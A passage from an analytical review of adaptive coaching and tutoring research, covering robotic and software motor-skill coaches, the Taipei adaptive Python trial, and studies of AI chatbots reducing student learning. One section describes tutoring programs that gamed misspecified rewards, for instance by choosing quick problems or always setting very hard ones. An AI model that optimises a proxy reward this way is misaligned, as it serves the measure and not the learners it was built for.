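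None of these results tests the guidance hypothesis directly. Patients in the robot group had many more hours of therapy than those who received only usual care, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the robot's help from that of extra practice. To separate them, researchers would have to give everyone the same amount of practice and vary only the help.

### Fading the help

*Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 48 people in a racing simulator. The computer controlled the speed, and the participants only steered. Everyone drove eight runs without help and then 25 practice runs, took a ten-minute break, and drove eight more runs without help.

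One group practised alone. Another had full help, in which a motor turned the steering wheel along a good path and cancelled the driver's own effort as far as possible. For the third group, help began at this level (100) and gradually fell to zero. After each run, the software calculated a change in the level of help from the driver's score out of 100:

change in help = 0.8 × (90 − score) if the score is below 90

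change in help = 1.5 × (90 − score) if the score is 90 or above

A driver who scored 70 would therefore get 16 points more help, and one who scored 96 would get 9 points less. The software limited each change to between −15 and +25, then averaged the result with a preset curve that fell over the session. It also kept the help between upper and lower limits that fell over the session, so even struggling drivers eventually had to take over. After run 23, nobody in this group got any help.

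| Practice | Score before practice | Score near the end of practice | Score afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 43.5 | About 70 | 68.0 |
| Full help | 39.2 | About 95 | 63.4 |
| Fading help | 49.6 | About 85 | 86.8 |

The full-help group scored best during practice and worst afterwards, though not significantly worse than the people who practised alone. The fading group did significantly better than both and finished every run. It had started slightly ahead, so improvement is a fairer comparison than final score. Its members improved by 37 points on average, compared with 24 or 25 in the other groups.

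Contrary to the simple learning rule, fading help worked much better than no help. It may have shown drivers the best line through each bend while still making them take over the steering. The full-help group improved as much as people who practised alone, even though they had almost no control while practising. They may have learned by feeling the wheel turn, or from the 16 runs they drove without help before and after practice.

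Shen and colleagues' experiment supports gradually reducing help. It doesn't show that adjusting the reduction to each driver's score made any difference, because they didn't include a group whose help was reduced on a fixed schedule.

### Finding the skill a person is ready to learn

A driver may be bad at several skills, so a coach also has to choose which one to teach. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) presents Z-COACH, a system that makes this choice. It draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. If a driver does much better at a skill with help, Z-COACH treats that skill as one they are ready to learn.

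To measure the gap, drivers take some laps alone and some under shared autonomy, with the computer supplying 80% of each command. Another program divides an expert's laps into segments and estimates how likely each segment is to involve each skill. Z-COACH then scores every skill:

readiness = sum over segments of [relevance of the skill × (score with help − score alone)]

Suppose a driver scores 40 alone and 70 with help on a hairpin bend, where steering has a relevance of 0.8 and throttle has 0.2. On a straight, where steering has a relevance of 0.1 and throttle has 0.9, they score 60 alone and 65 with help. Their readiness is 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 24.5 for steering and 0.2 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 for throttle. In a segment that involves only braking, they score 20 alone and 25 with help, so their readiness for braking is 5. A coach who always chose the weakest skill would start with braking,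 but Z-COACH would choose steering because it has the highest readiness.

Srivastava and colleagues checked this measure against a professional racing coach, who watched videos of 20 drivers and ranked the order in which each should work on steering, braking and throttle. Z-COACH's rankings agreed with his more than 90% of the time. Agreement fell significantly when the researchers replaced the assisted scores with a constant, so the assisted laps did add information. This was in doubt because, if the computer does 80% of the driving, everyone might score about the same with help, and the formula would then just pick whatever the driver did worst alone.

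The 90% figure covers only the ten drivers who had strong help. Agreement was lower for the other ten, whose computer supplied just 5% of each command. The coach thought most people should work on throttle before braking, and he put braking first for only two of the 20, so a method that almost never recommended braking would have matched his rankings quite often. His rankings are also an expert's opinion about what to teach, and people might not learn fastest in that order.

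Once Z-COACH has chosen a skill, it leaves that control entirely to the driver and provides 80% of the input to the other two. For example, someone learning to steer gets help with the throttle and brakes but not with the steering wheel.

The study had 50 participants, none of whom had driven on a racetrack. The researchers used the first 20 to decide how strong the assistance should be when measuring readiness, and randomly assigned only the last 30 to five minutes of coaching or self-practice. Everyone then drove three laps without help. The table shows how much people's driving changed from their first unassisted laps.

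| Measure | Self-practice | Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −11 s | −29 s |
| Lane invasions (crossing lane lines or leaving the track) | −3.4 | −33.5 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | +2.1 | −6.6 |
| Share of laps finished within three minutes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Consistency between laps | +2.6 | +2.4 |

The differences in lap time, lane invasions and jerk were statistically significant. Coaching gave no advantage in consistency.

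These are large differences for five minutes of practice, but they don't show that choosing the right skill mattered. The coached drivers also had a computer handling most of two controls, and the researchers told them which skill to practise. No group received the same coaching on a randomly chosen skill, so we can't tell whether the readiness formula was necessary.

The lap-time advantage may also depend on the details of the coaching, since a similar method, proximal state nudging, led to better smoothness than self-practice but not better lap times.

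Drivers found Z-COACH's coaching more challenging than the earlier strong help, but rated the two about equally helpful. One driver said they felt no improvement while practising steering but noticed one in the final laps. A coach that relied on people's impressions during practice might have dropped an exercise that was working.

### Drills for weak skills

An earlier system gave people drills on the skills they found hardest. In *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) used it to teach people to park a simulated car with a joystick and to write Balinese characters with a mouse or trackpad.

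The software split experts' movements into short skills and looked for skills that an expert used in a task but the student didn't. Missing an early skill counted for more, because a student who fails at the start may never get a chance to show the later ones. The software then built drills that combined each weak skill with skills experts often used alongside it, such as a pen stroke and the one that usually follows.

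People who practised separate skills improved significantly more than people who practised whole tasks for about the same time. Personal drills led to slightly more improvement than practising common skills separately, but the differences were not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p ≈ 0.06 for writing and 0.09 for parking). Drills chosen at random were no better than practising separate skills.

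In the parking task, people who had personal drills tried reversing into a space 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The expert also reversed in those cases. Yet people who had practised separate skills rated their sessions more helpful, perhaps because reversing was frustrating to learn.

### Planning practice around a hidden skill

Kamboj and colleagues avoided the guidance problem altogether, because their software only chose the next of four targets and the hand exoskeleton never pushed.

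The task was hard because 20 finger joints controlled a cursor that moved in only two dimensions. Many hand movements had the same effect, so someone could reach a target without learning much about how the controls worked. The researchers therefore tried to estimate each person's internal model of the controls. They represented it with eight numbers, which described how the person thought four basic patterns of finger movement affected the cursor.

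The software tracked those numbers with a particle filter, using the person's finger and cursor movements. To choose a target, the software simulated how the person might learn from different sequences of four targets, of which there are at most 256. After each simulated trial, it calculated:

cost = *a* × error in the internal model + *b* × distance from the target + *c* × deviation from a straight path

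The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much learning counts compared with performance. The planner added up the expected costs, with a separate weight for the last trial, and found the sequence of targets with the lowest total. It then set only the first target and planned again after the person had tried it. This method is called *model predictive control*. Because the planner looks ahead, it can set a target that leads to a clumsy movement now if practising that movement should improve the next few trials.

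In pilot tests, the planner sometimes alternated between the same two targets, which people found tiring and monotonous. The researchers made its choices partly random:

probability of a target ∝ exp(−(its cost − lowest cost) / τ)

A higher τ makes the choice more random. In the experiment, τ was 0.2, so if the four targets had costs of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, the software would choose them 53%, 32%, 12% and 3% of the time.

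Randomness can also reduce the harm from planning practice with a wrong learner model. In simulations, the researchers planned one learner's practice using a model fitted to someone else. The learner did worse, especially when the planner looked further ahead and so relied more on the wrong model. A little randomness improved the results, but too much made them worse again. With the right model, any randomness slowed learning. The best τ with the wrong model was 0.03, far below the value in the human experiment. The researchers didn't vary τ with people, so the evidence for this benefit comes only from simulations.

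The 36 participants each completed 480 trials. One group of 12 got random targets, another got targets chosen by the planner, and the third got targets chosen by the rule that picked each person's worst target. On average, the planner group reached 80% learning (an estimated error of about 0.2 in the internal model) in 109 fewer trials than the random group and 80 fewer than the worst-target group.

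The advantage over random targets is 23% in the paper's abstract but 27% in the main text, while the advantage over the worst-target group is 17% in both. The trial counts fit the abstract better. The advantage was 109 trials over the random group and 80 over the worst-target group. If 109 trials were 27% of the random group's average, 80 trials would be about 21% of the worst-target group's average. If 109 trials were 23%, 80 trials would be about 18%, which is closer to the reported 17%.

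A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the random group took part before the others, because the researchers needed its data to fit the learner model. Any later change in the participants or in how the researchers ran the sessions could therefore have affected the result.

The software also used the same learner model to plan and to estimate people's skill. If the model wrongly assumed that moving between two particular targets taught people a lot, the planner would choose those targets often and the skill estimate would rise too quickly. The particle filter would use the person's real movements to correct some of this error, but perhaps not all of it.

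The straightness of the cursor's path is a more independent measure, because the researchers could calculate it without the learner model. It isn't fully independent, since the planner was also designed to make paths straighter. Over the whole session, the planned group's paths were straighter than either other group's (p < 0.0001 for both). The planned group took about 50 trials to reach the strictest standard of straightness, compared with 79 for the random group. On three looser standards, there was no significant difference.

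The straightness of participants' paths also gives a reason to doubt the skill estimates. The worst-target group reached 80% estimated learning 29 trials sooner than the random group, but its paths were less straight over the session (p = 0.0001). Its paths may have been less straight because its members kept practising difficult targets. A final test in which everyone reached for the same targets would have helped to show whether this was the reason.

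### How long the skills last

Basalp and colleagues recommend waiting at least 24 hours before testing what someone has learned, so that the temporary effects of training can wear off. None of the experiments with software coaches reports a test that late.

| Study | Test without help | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, fading help | Eight runs | After a ten-minute break |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Z-COACH | Three laps | Same session |
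| Srivastava and colleagues, drills | Five new tasks | Same session |
| Kamboj and colleagues, planned targets | No separate test, but all practice was without help | During practice |
| Rodgers and colleagues, stroke robot | Test of arm function | At the end of the 12 weeks and about three months later |

The delay could matter most for the drivers who had full help in practice. Shen and colleagues think the sudden return of normal steering confused these drivers, who turned late and ran wide. Some of their poor scores may reflect a few minutes of confusion rather than a lack of learning. If so, they should do better the next day after a few laps to get used to the wheel, but if they had come to depend on the help, they would still do badly.

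## Does adapting the order of practice help students learn?

Programs that adapt the order of practice have usually helped people memorise separate facts, such as foreign words. The evidence is weaker for subjects like maths and programming, in which each topic builds on earlier ones. One of the best tests in such a subject took place in a five-month Python course in Taipei. Students did slightly better on the final exam when software chose the difficulty of their practice problems. But the software also gave them harder problems, so it is unclear whether matching the problems to each student helped.

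### Fifty years of experiments

Teaching was one of the first uses of planning under uncertainty. In 1962 Richard Smallwood described a computerised teaching machine that used a student's answers to decide what to show next. Smallwood's student Edward Sondik later studied the general problem of planning when the true state is hidden, and this work became the theory of POMDPs.

By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 controlled experiments in which a program used student data to learn a rule for choosing the next activity. In 21, students did significantly better with the learned rule than with every alternative. Four found a benefit only for weaker students, and in another four, students did better with the rule than with some alternatives but not others. Ten found no significant difference, and in one, students did better with the alternative. The results depended heavily on what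 the program was putting in order.

| What the program ordered | How the learned rule did |
|---|---|
| Separate facts, such as vocabulary | Better than the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments |
| Examples of a single concept | Better than at least some alternatives in most experiments |
| Types of activity, such as worked examples and problems | Better in four of ten experiments, and better only for weaker students in four more |
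| Topics that build on each other | Never better than all the alternatives |

The programs that taught vocabulary could use good theories of memory. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson taught people German words using a model in which each word is unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. His program always picked the word most likely to become permanently learned on the next try. Compared with students who got the words in random order, its students did 108% better and students who chose their own words did 53% better. Two experiments that used a simpler model, which left out forgetting, found no benefit from adapting the order.

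Researchers had no comparable theory of how to order topics in maths. The students in those experiments had also usually seen the material in class, so they had less left to learn and differed more in what they already knew.

Experiments that found a benefit often used weak comparisons. Among them, 71% tested the learned rule only against random orders or other learned rules that nobody had shown to work, compared with 35% of the rest. Results were also worse in real classrooms, where three of 15 experiments found a clear benefit and four found one only for weaker students.

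Later trials have been mixed too. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues list nine published since 2020, six of which favoured the adaptive program. Some of these didn't test the order of practice on its own. One, with about 2,900 pupils in UK secondary schools, compared a whole maths platform with the existing curriculum. In a trial with 1,900 children aged 10 to 12 in Belize, a personalised program led to significant gains in English but not in maths.

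More powerful algorithms don't guarantee better results. In *Real-World Testing Matters*, Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin (2025) tried to improve children's reading with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which action to take. Both the children who used it and the comparison group became better readers, with no significant difference between them. Motivation fell in both groups.

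### How the Taipei tutor chose the next problem

The Taipei trial isolated the order of practice unusually well because all students watched the same recorded lectures, practised on the same platform and had the same chatbot, which could give hints but was instructed not to give direct answers. Each of the ten modules had a bank of 40 problems at four levels, from easy to very hard. Students typically had to solve 15 problems per module, and they had to get each one right before moving on.

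Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. One group got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other group, software chose the difficulty of each new problem.

The software described a student's knowledge state in each module with three numbers: a starting level, a ceiling and a learning speed. It measured skill by effort, meaning the number of serious attempts the student would need to solve a standard problem, so lower effort means greater skill. After each problem, it updated the effort as follows:

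new effort = final effort + (old effort − final effort) × exp(−speed × (1.2 + level))

Final effort, which corresponds to the ceiling, is the effort that remains however much the student practises. The difficulty level runs from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). In this model, every problem helps, harder problems always help more, and students never forget.

The software couldn't observe effort directly, so it estimated it from the number of attempts a student made. The expected number is:

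expected attempts = 0.9 × new effort × (1 + level)

By this equation, a very hard problem takes a student four times as many attempts as an easy one. The factor of 0.9 allows for a 10% chance of a slip, but it lowers the number of attempts when slips should raise it. This probably matters little because the factor is the same for everyone.

Attempts are hard to count because students often resubmit code after fixing only a typo or the spacing. A language model therefore compared each student's successive versions and counted only those that changed how the program worked. These counts explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

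A language model also scored students' conversations with the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does scored higher than asking for the answer. These scores went into a separate program, not the equations above. The program used a student's earlier work to predict whether they would learn quickly or slowly in the next module. Adding the information extracted by language models raised its AUC from 0.64 to 0.72.

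### One update, step by step

The software tracked each student with a particle filter, whose weighted guesses came from earlier students. Suppose it has only two equally weighted guesses, a slow learner with a speed of 0.1 and a fast learner with a speed of 0.5. Both have a starting effort of 5 and a final effort of 1. The student solves an easy problem in two serious attempts.

| Step | Slow learner | Fast learner |
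|---|---|---|
| Probability before the problem | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New effort | 4.55 | 3.20 |
| Expected attempts | 4.09 | 2.88 |
| Chance of exactly two attempts | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Probability after the problem | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The chances in the fourth row come from the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. Bayes' rule then gives the last row. If the student had needed five attempts, the probability that they were a fast learner would have fallen to 0.37.

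To choose the next problem, the software simulated 50 possible futures for each of the four levels, looking ten problems ahead, and picked the level with the highest average reward. The reward measured how close a problem was to the level the researchers considered right for the student's progress, not how much the student learned. It was 1 for a problem at that level and dropped by 0.25 for each level above or below it.

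The right level was easy while more than 60% of the gap between starting and final effort remained, medium from 60% to 40%, hard from 40% to 20%, and very hard below 20%. The researchers chose these cut-offs by hand, using data from a pilot study.

In the example, a slow learner would have 89% of the gap left and should get another easy problem. A fast learner would have 55% left and should get a medium one. If the software considered only the next problem, it would choose a medium one, which has an expected reward of 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.75 = 0.91, compared with 0.84 for an easy one. After five attempts, it would have chosen an easy one.

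### What the trial found

The course ran from February to June 2025 in ten Taipei high schools. Chung and colleagues analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. In the two-hour exam, students predicted what short programs would print and wrote programs of their own. They wrote their answers by hand, without digital devices, so the exam measured what they could do without help.

Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher than the fixed-order group after adjustment for background (p < 0.05). The gain was about 3.5 points out of 100, compared with a fixed-order average of about 32. The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 0.02 to 0.28 SD, from almost nothing to a useful improvement.

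The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching style. It asked some students to explain their reasoning, gave others structured practice and acted as a study partner to the rest. The styles made no significant difference to exam results.

Beginners gained 0.215 SD from the adaptive order, while students who already knew some Python gained 0.008 SD. This gives some reason to think that beginners benefit more, although the difference between the two groups was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.066). Estimated gains were also larger in less selective schools, at 0.173 SD compared with 0.039 SD in more selective ones. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.328), so the trial gives little reason to think that adaptive practice narrows the gap between schools.

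### The missing students and the months of schooling

Leaving out more than a quarter of the students could have biased the result, but the share left out was almost the same in both groups (26.7% with the fixed order and 26.2% with the adaptive one). In the driving-test trial described earlier, the shares were quite different.

Of the 277 missing students, 94 did not take the exam and 29 were in a classroom where the researchers found cheating. The researchers had registered both exclusions in advance. The other 154 were final-year students on a faster schedule. Because of technical delays, the adaptive software started a month into their course, which was about half over by then.

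It is reasonable to leave out the final-year students, who barely received the treatment, but including them lowers the gain to 0.114 SD, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers had also planned to study university students, but delays kept the software from working reliably there, and they don't report those results. The trial therefore shows what the software did where it worked as intended. A school that adopted it might have technical trouble too, and would probably see a smaller benefit.

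Chung and colleagues say that a gain of 0.15 SD equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. They assume that students in strong school systems improve by 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, so 0.15 SD is half to three quarters of a year's progress.

This conversion makes the result sound more impressive than it is. The yearly rates describe progress in broader skills, while this exam covered a single course the students had just taken. Scores on a narrow test of recent material are usually much easier to raise. Even if the conversion were valid, the statistical uncertainty would put the gain anywhere from less than one month to about 17 months. The gain of 3.5 points out of 100 is easier to interpret.

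### Better matched or just harder?

The adaptive group might have learned more because each student got problems at the right level, or because the problems were harder. The researchers' simulations make the second explanation hard to dismiss. The table shows the average level they assigned to simulated students, on the 0-to-3 scale.

| Method | Fast learners | Slow learners |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive software | 2.76 | 2.68 |
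| Planner that knows the student's true state | 2.80 | 2.27 |
| Fixed order | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The adaptive software treated fast and slow learners almost alike, and gave both much harder problems than the fixed order, in which nine of the 15 problems were easy. The difference in difficulty was probably smaller in the real course, because everyone had to do at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. Chung and colleagues describe the adaptive group's problems there as only somewhat harder on average. Still, a fixed order that moved on from easy problems sooner might have worked just as well.

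The researchers tried to rule this out with data from their pilot study, in which some students got problems of random difficulty. Among 28 of these students, harder problems did not significantly improve exam scores (p = 0.283). But the estimated benefit was 0.417 SD for each extra level of difficulty. At that rate, raising the average difficulty by about a third of a level would produce the whole gain in the main trial. The pilot was far too small to show that difficulty didn't matter.

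The pilot offers some evidence for matching, since harder problems seemed to help students with Python experience much more than beginners. If difficulty alone explained the main result, experienced students should have gained the most, but beginners did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the pilot had only 28 students and the difference between groups in the main trial is uncertain.

Chung and colleagues favour another explanation, that the adaptive order kept students engaged. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer on them and made more attempts. The researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated how much the adaptive order increased practice time and how strongly practice time predicted exam scores among otherwise similar students. Combining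 the two gave an effect through practice time of 0.193 SD, more than the total effect of 0.162 SD in that analysis. The estimated effect through attempts was 0.153 SD.

However, the researchers did not assign practice time at random. Diligent students may both practise longer and do better in exams, and the background survey wouldn't fully capture diligence. The researchers calculate that the effect through practice time would disappear if unmeasured influences on practice time and on exam scores had a correlation of about 0.3, which is not very high for something like diligence.

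Harder problems would also increase the time students spend, because in the software's equation, students need more attempts at higher levels whether or not they are more engaged. A language model rated the adaptive group's conversations with the chatbot as better, but harder problems may just give students more to ask about.

The adaptive order added about 173 seconds per problem, or around seven hours over 150 problems. The researchers are right that lessons didn't get longer, but students did more work, and a fixed order with seven more hours of practice might have produced the same gain.

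None of this shows that the learner model was right, because even a wrong model could improve on a fixed order that kept students on easy problems for too long. In simulations, a planner that looked only one problem ahead averaged a reward of 0.931, compared with 0.942 for the full software. Removing the language models' information from the starting guess lowered the reward only to 0.935. These simulations assumed that students learn exactly as the model describes, so they can't test that assumption either.

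A third group could have separated the effect of matching from the effect of difficulty. Each member would get the sequence that the software had chosen for someone else, so the problems would be just as hard overall but not matched to the individual. If the adaptive group still did better, the matching would explain the difference.

### Rewards that favour the wrong lessons

A program that learns how to order practice optimizes whatever its reward measures. In 2000, researchers trained an arithmetic tutor to reduce the time students spent on each problem. It succeeded, but a tutor can do this by choosing quick problems, whether or not they teach anything. Another program learned to increase the number of levels players completed in a fractions game, which is also not the same as learning fractions.

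Chung and colleagues ran into this issue when they trained an alternative to their planner by trial and error in simulation. The reward was meant to favour problems at the right level, but the alternative learned to set very hard problems every time.

This happens because very hard problems teach the most in this model, so they soon become the "right" level for any student who keeps being given them. With the fastest learner the model allows, a program that always sets very hard problems loses reward only on the first one, and earns 95% of the maximum over 15 problems. With the slowest, it still earns 85%. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for setting hard problems too early. A real beginner given only very hard problems might have given up, but the model could not represent that.

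*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) studied a simulated tutor that could teach, quiz or review. The tutor earned 1 point for each correct quiz answer and 500 when the student mastered everything. It lost 0.2 points for each wrong answer and 1 point for every step. The simulated students never forgot. After training, the tutor chose quizzes 36% to 39% of the time, compared with a third for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. Hallmark attributes the extra quizzing to the immediate points for correct answers.

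This is a mild preference. The percentages don't show the larger change, which was in the number of steps. The trained tutor needed about 26 steps to bring a student to mastery, while the fixed cycle needed about 37. The version that favoured quizzes most therefore gave about ten quizzes per student, fewer than the fixed cycle's 12. Reviews fell much further, from about 12 to eight. A tutor has little reason to review when students can't forget, so the lack of forgetting may matter more than the points for quizzes. With real students, this tutor would probably finish sooner than the fixed cycle but leave them remembering less.

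The trained tutor's reported total reward in this simulation, about 125 points per student, is hard to reconcile with a 500-point bonus and only 26 steps. Hallmark describes the work as in progress and did not test it on people.

One remedy is to reward the program for what students learn. The program in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* chose activities for Amazon employees taking an online course in linear algebra. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, that program's reward was based on the difference between a person's test scores before and after the course.

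A program that learns from final test scores gets only one score per student, so it needs many students. The scores can also mislead if weaker students drop out before the test. The researchers in the linear algebra study therefore looked at learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together, and found that their program compared well with two other ways of assigning activities.

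## When does an AI tutor leave people knowing less?

The Taipei software chose the practice problems, but students still had to solve them. A general chatbot can solve the problems for them, and a student who hands over their homework loses the practice. The chatbot then influences what the student learns, even if its makers had no plan to do so.

Most students in trials have not ended up worse off. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised trials in which some students had access to AI and everyone later took a test without it. On average, access raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Losses come mainly from settings where students could use AI to skip the work that would have taught them.

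### Copying instead of practising

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial that found harm. Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised maths and then took an exam without AI in the same session. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat window for the language model GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, which had the same model but gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. A third had no AI.

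| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam scores, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower (−0.19 SD) |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same (−0.01 SD) |

The SD figures, which come from Contractor and Reyes, imply that the 17% loss was about 5 points out of 100, from an average of about 31. GPT Base sometimes gave wrong answers, and according to the psychology news site PsyPost, students copied those too. As with robots that guide people's movements, the help kept students from making mistakes they would have learned from.

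The hints prevented this loss. Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice grades but did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone.

Adults learning at work can end up knowing less in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

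The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the others about 65% (p = 0.010). The paper reports the gap as 17%, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

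| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

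The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%. The twelve in the last three rows used AI more carefully and averaged 69%, only about the same as people with no AI. The 86% comes from just two people. Participants chose their own style, so those who asked about concepts might have scored well anyway. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, does not claim that the styles caused the differences in scores.

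### Giving up when the help stops

People who get used to quick answers may also stop trying. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The chatbot users then lost access to it without warning for the last three problems. They solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone from the start solved 74% and skipped 11%.

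Part of that gap arose because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak student with a chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI.

A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. Among the 585 people analysed, the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%, p = 0.019). The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.239). A loss of skill or effort after about 15 minutes therefore seems real but small. The evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

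Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Much of this gap could reflect who chose to ask for hints, so it isn't good evidence that hints are safer. Self-selection probably also explains a gap between two groups that practised without AI. The 37 people who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, while those who never had access solved 77%.

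AI help can raise homework scores without significantly changing exam scores, so a teacher who looks only at homework could overestimate how much students are learning from the tool. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a mathematics course on writing proofs in which 75 students got access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. Early access raised homework scores by about 2.6 points. On the next exam, taken without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the other group 71.5, a difference that was not significant.

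### Two years of homework in China

The trials so far lasted from minutes to a few months. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary school students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. About 80% of the students started using AI during that time, and the researchers compared the change in each user's scores with the change among students who never did.

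Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Their university entrance exam scores fell by 18%, though the full drop took about two years to appear.

About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI and got high marks on it. These users accounted for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same in exams.

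A 20% fall in monthly exam scores is a very large loss of 1.4 SD, or roughly 0.7 SD by the more usual measure, which uses the spread of scores within a single subject. Even the smaller figure is more than three times the loss in the Turkish trial. But students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimate is valid only if users and non-users would otherwise have improved at the same rate. A teenager who is losing interest in school might start using AI and stop revising in the same month, and the estimate would then include the whole decline as an effect of AI.

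The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. Losing interest in school could also produce that pattern. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, but also lacked random assignment.

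### The Maryland trial

AI could also reduce learning by drawing students away from the rest of a course. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied this in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, which covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose half of the instructors to add a GPT-4o assistant that could draw on the course materials.

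Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions.

Across all the courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers had grouped instructors who taught identical or similar courses and randomised within each group. If a group contains two different courses, one may be harder or marked more generously, which adds noise to the comparison. Using only sections of the same course removes that problem but leaves fewer instructors. In both versions, the effective sample is much smaller than 2,379 students, because one strict marker can lower the grades of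 a whole class.

Bartanen, an education professor, makes a more damaging objection in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). He argues that students used the assistant too little for it to plausibly have caused such large effects. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those users had a single session.

Some arithmetic supports him. If 15% of the students in the matched sections used the assistant, and it affected only them, each user's grade would have to fall by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. That would move an average student to around the bottom 1% of the class. Each user's participation would have to fall by 6 SD.

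The assistant might also have affected non-users. For example, students may feel freer to use ChatGPT when their instructor promotes an official AI tool. But differences between the instructors are at least as likely an explanation. An instructor who sets two online quizzes will record less participation than one who sets ten, however hard their students work. With so few instructors, randomisation can easily leave differences like this between the two groups.

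The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI displaced learning. It is even weaker evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. It does show that about 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and that fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

### Tutors that students ignore

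*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers available by October 2025 and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, none of them about school students in the United States. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) has since reported a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen students in daily remedial maths sessions used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, set to coach rather than give answers.

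Students' maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low note that practice on Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains, so the AI tutor may have added little.

Students made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Nobody seems to have learned less because of this, but a school that paid for a personal tutor was mostly getting a website for practice exercises.

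Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would produce a gain of up to 0.14 SD. Even that gain is modest, and it includes the effect of the practice as well as the tutor.

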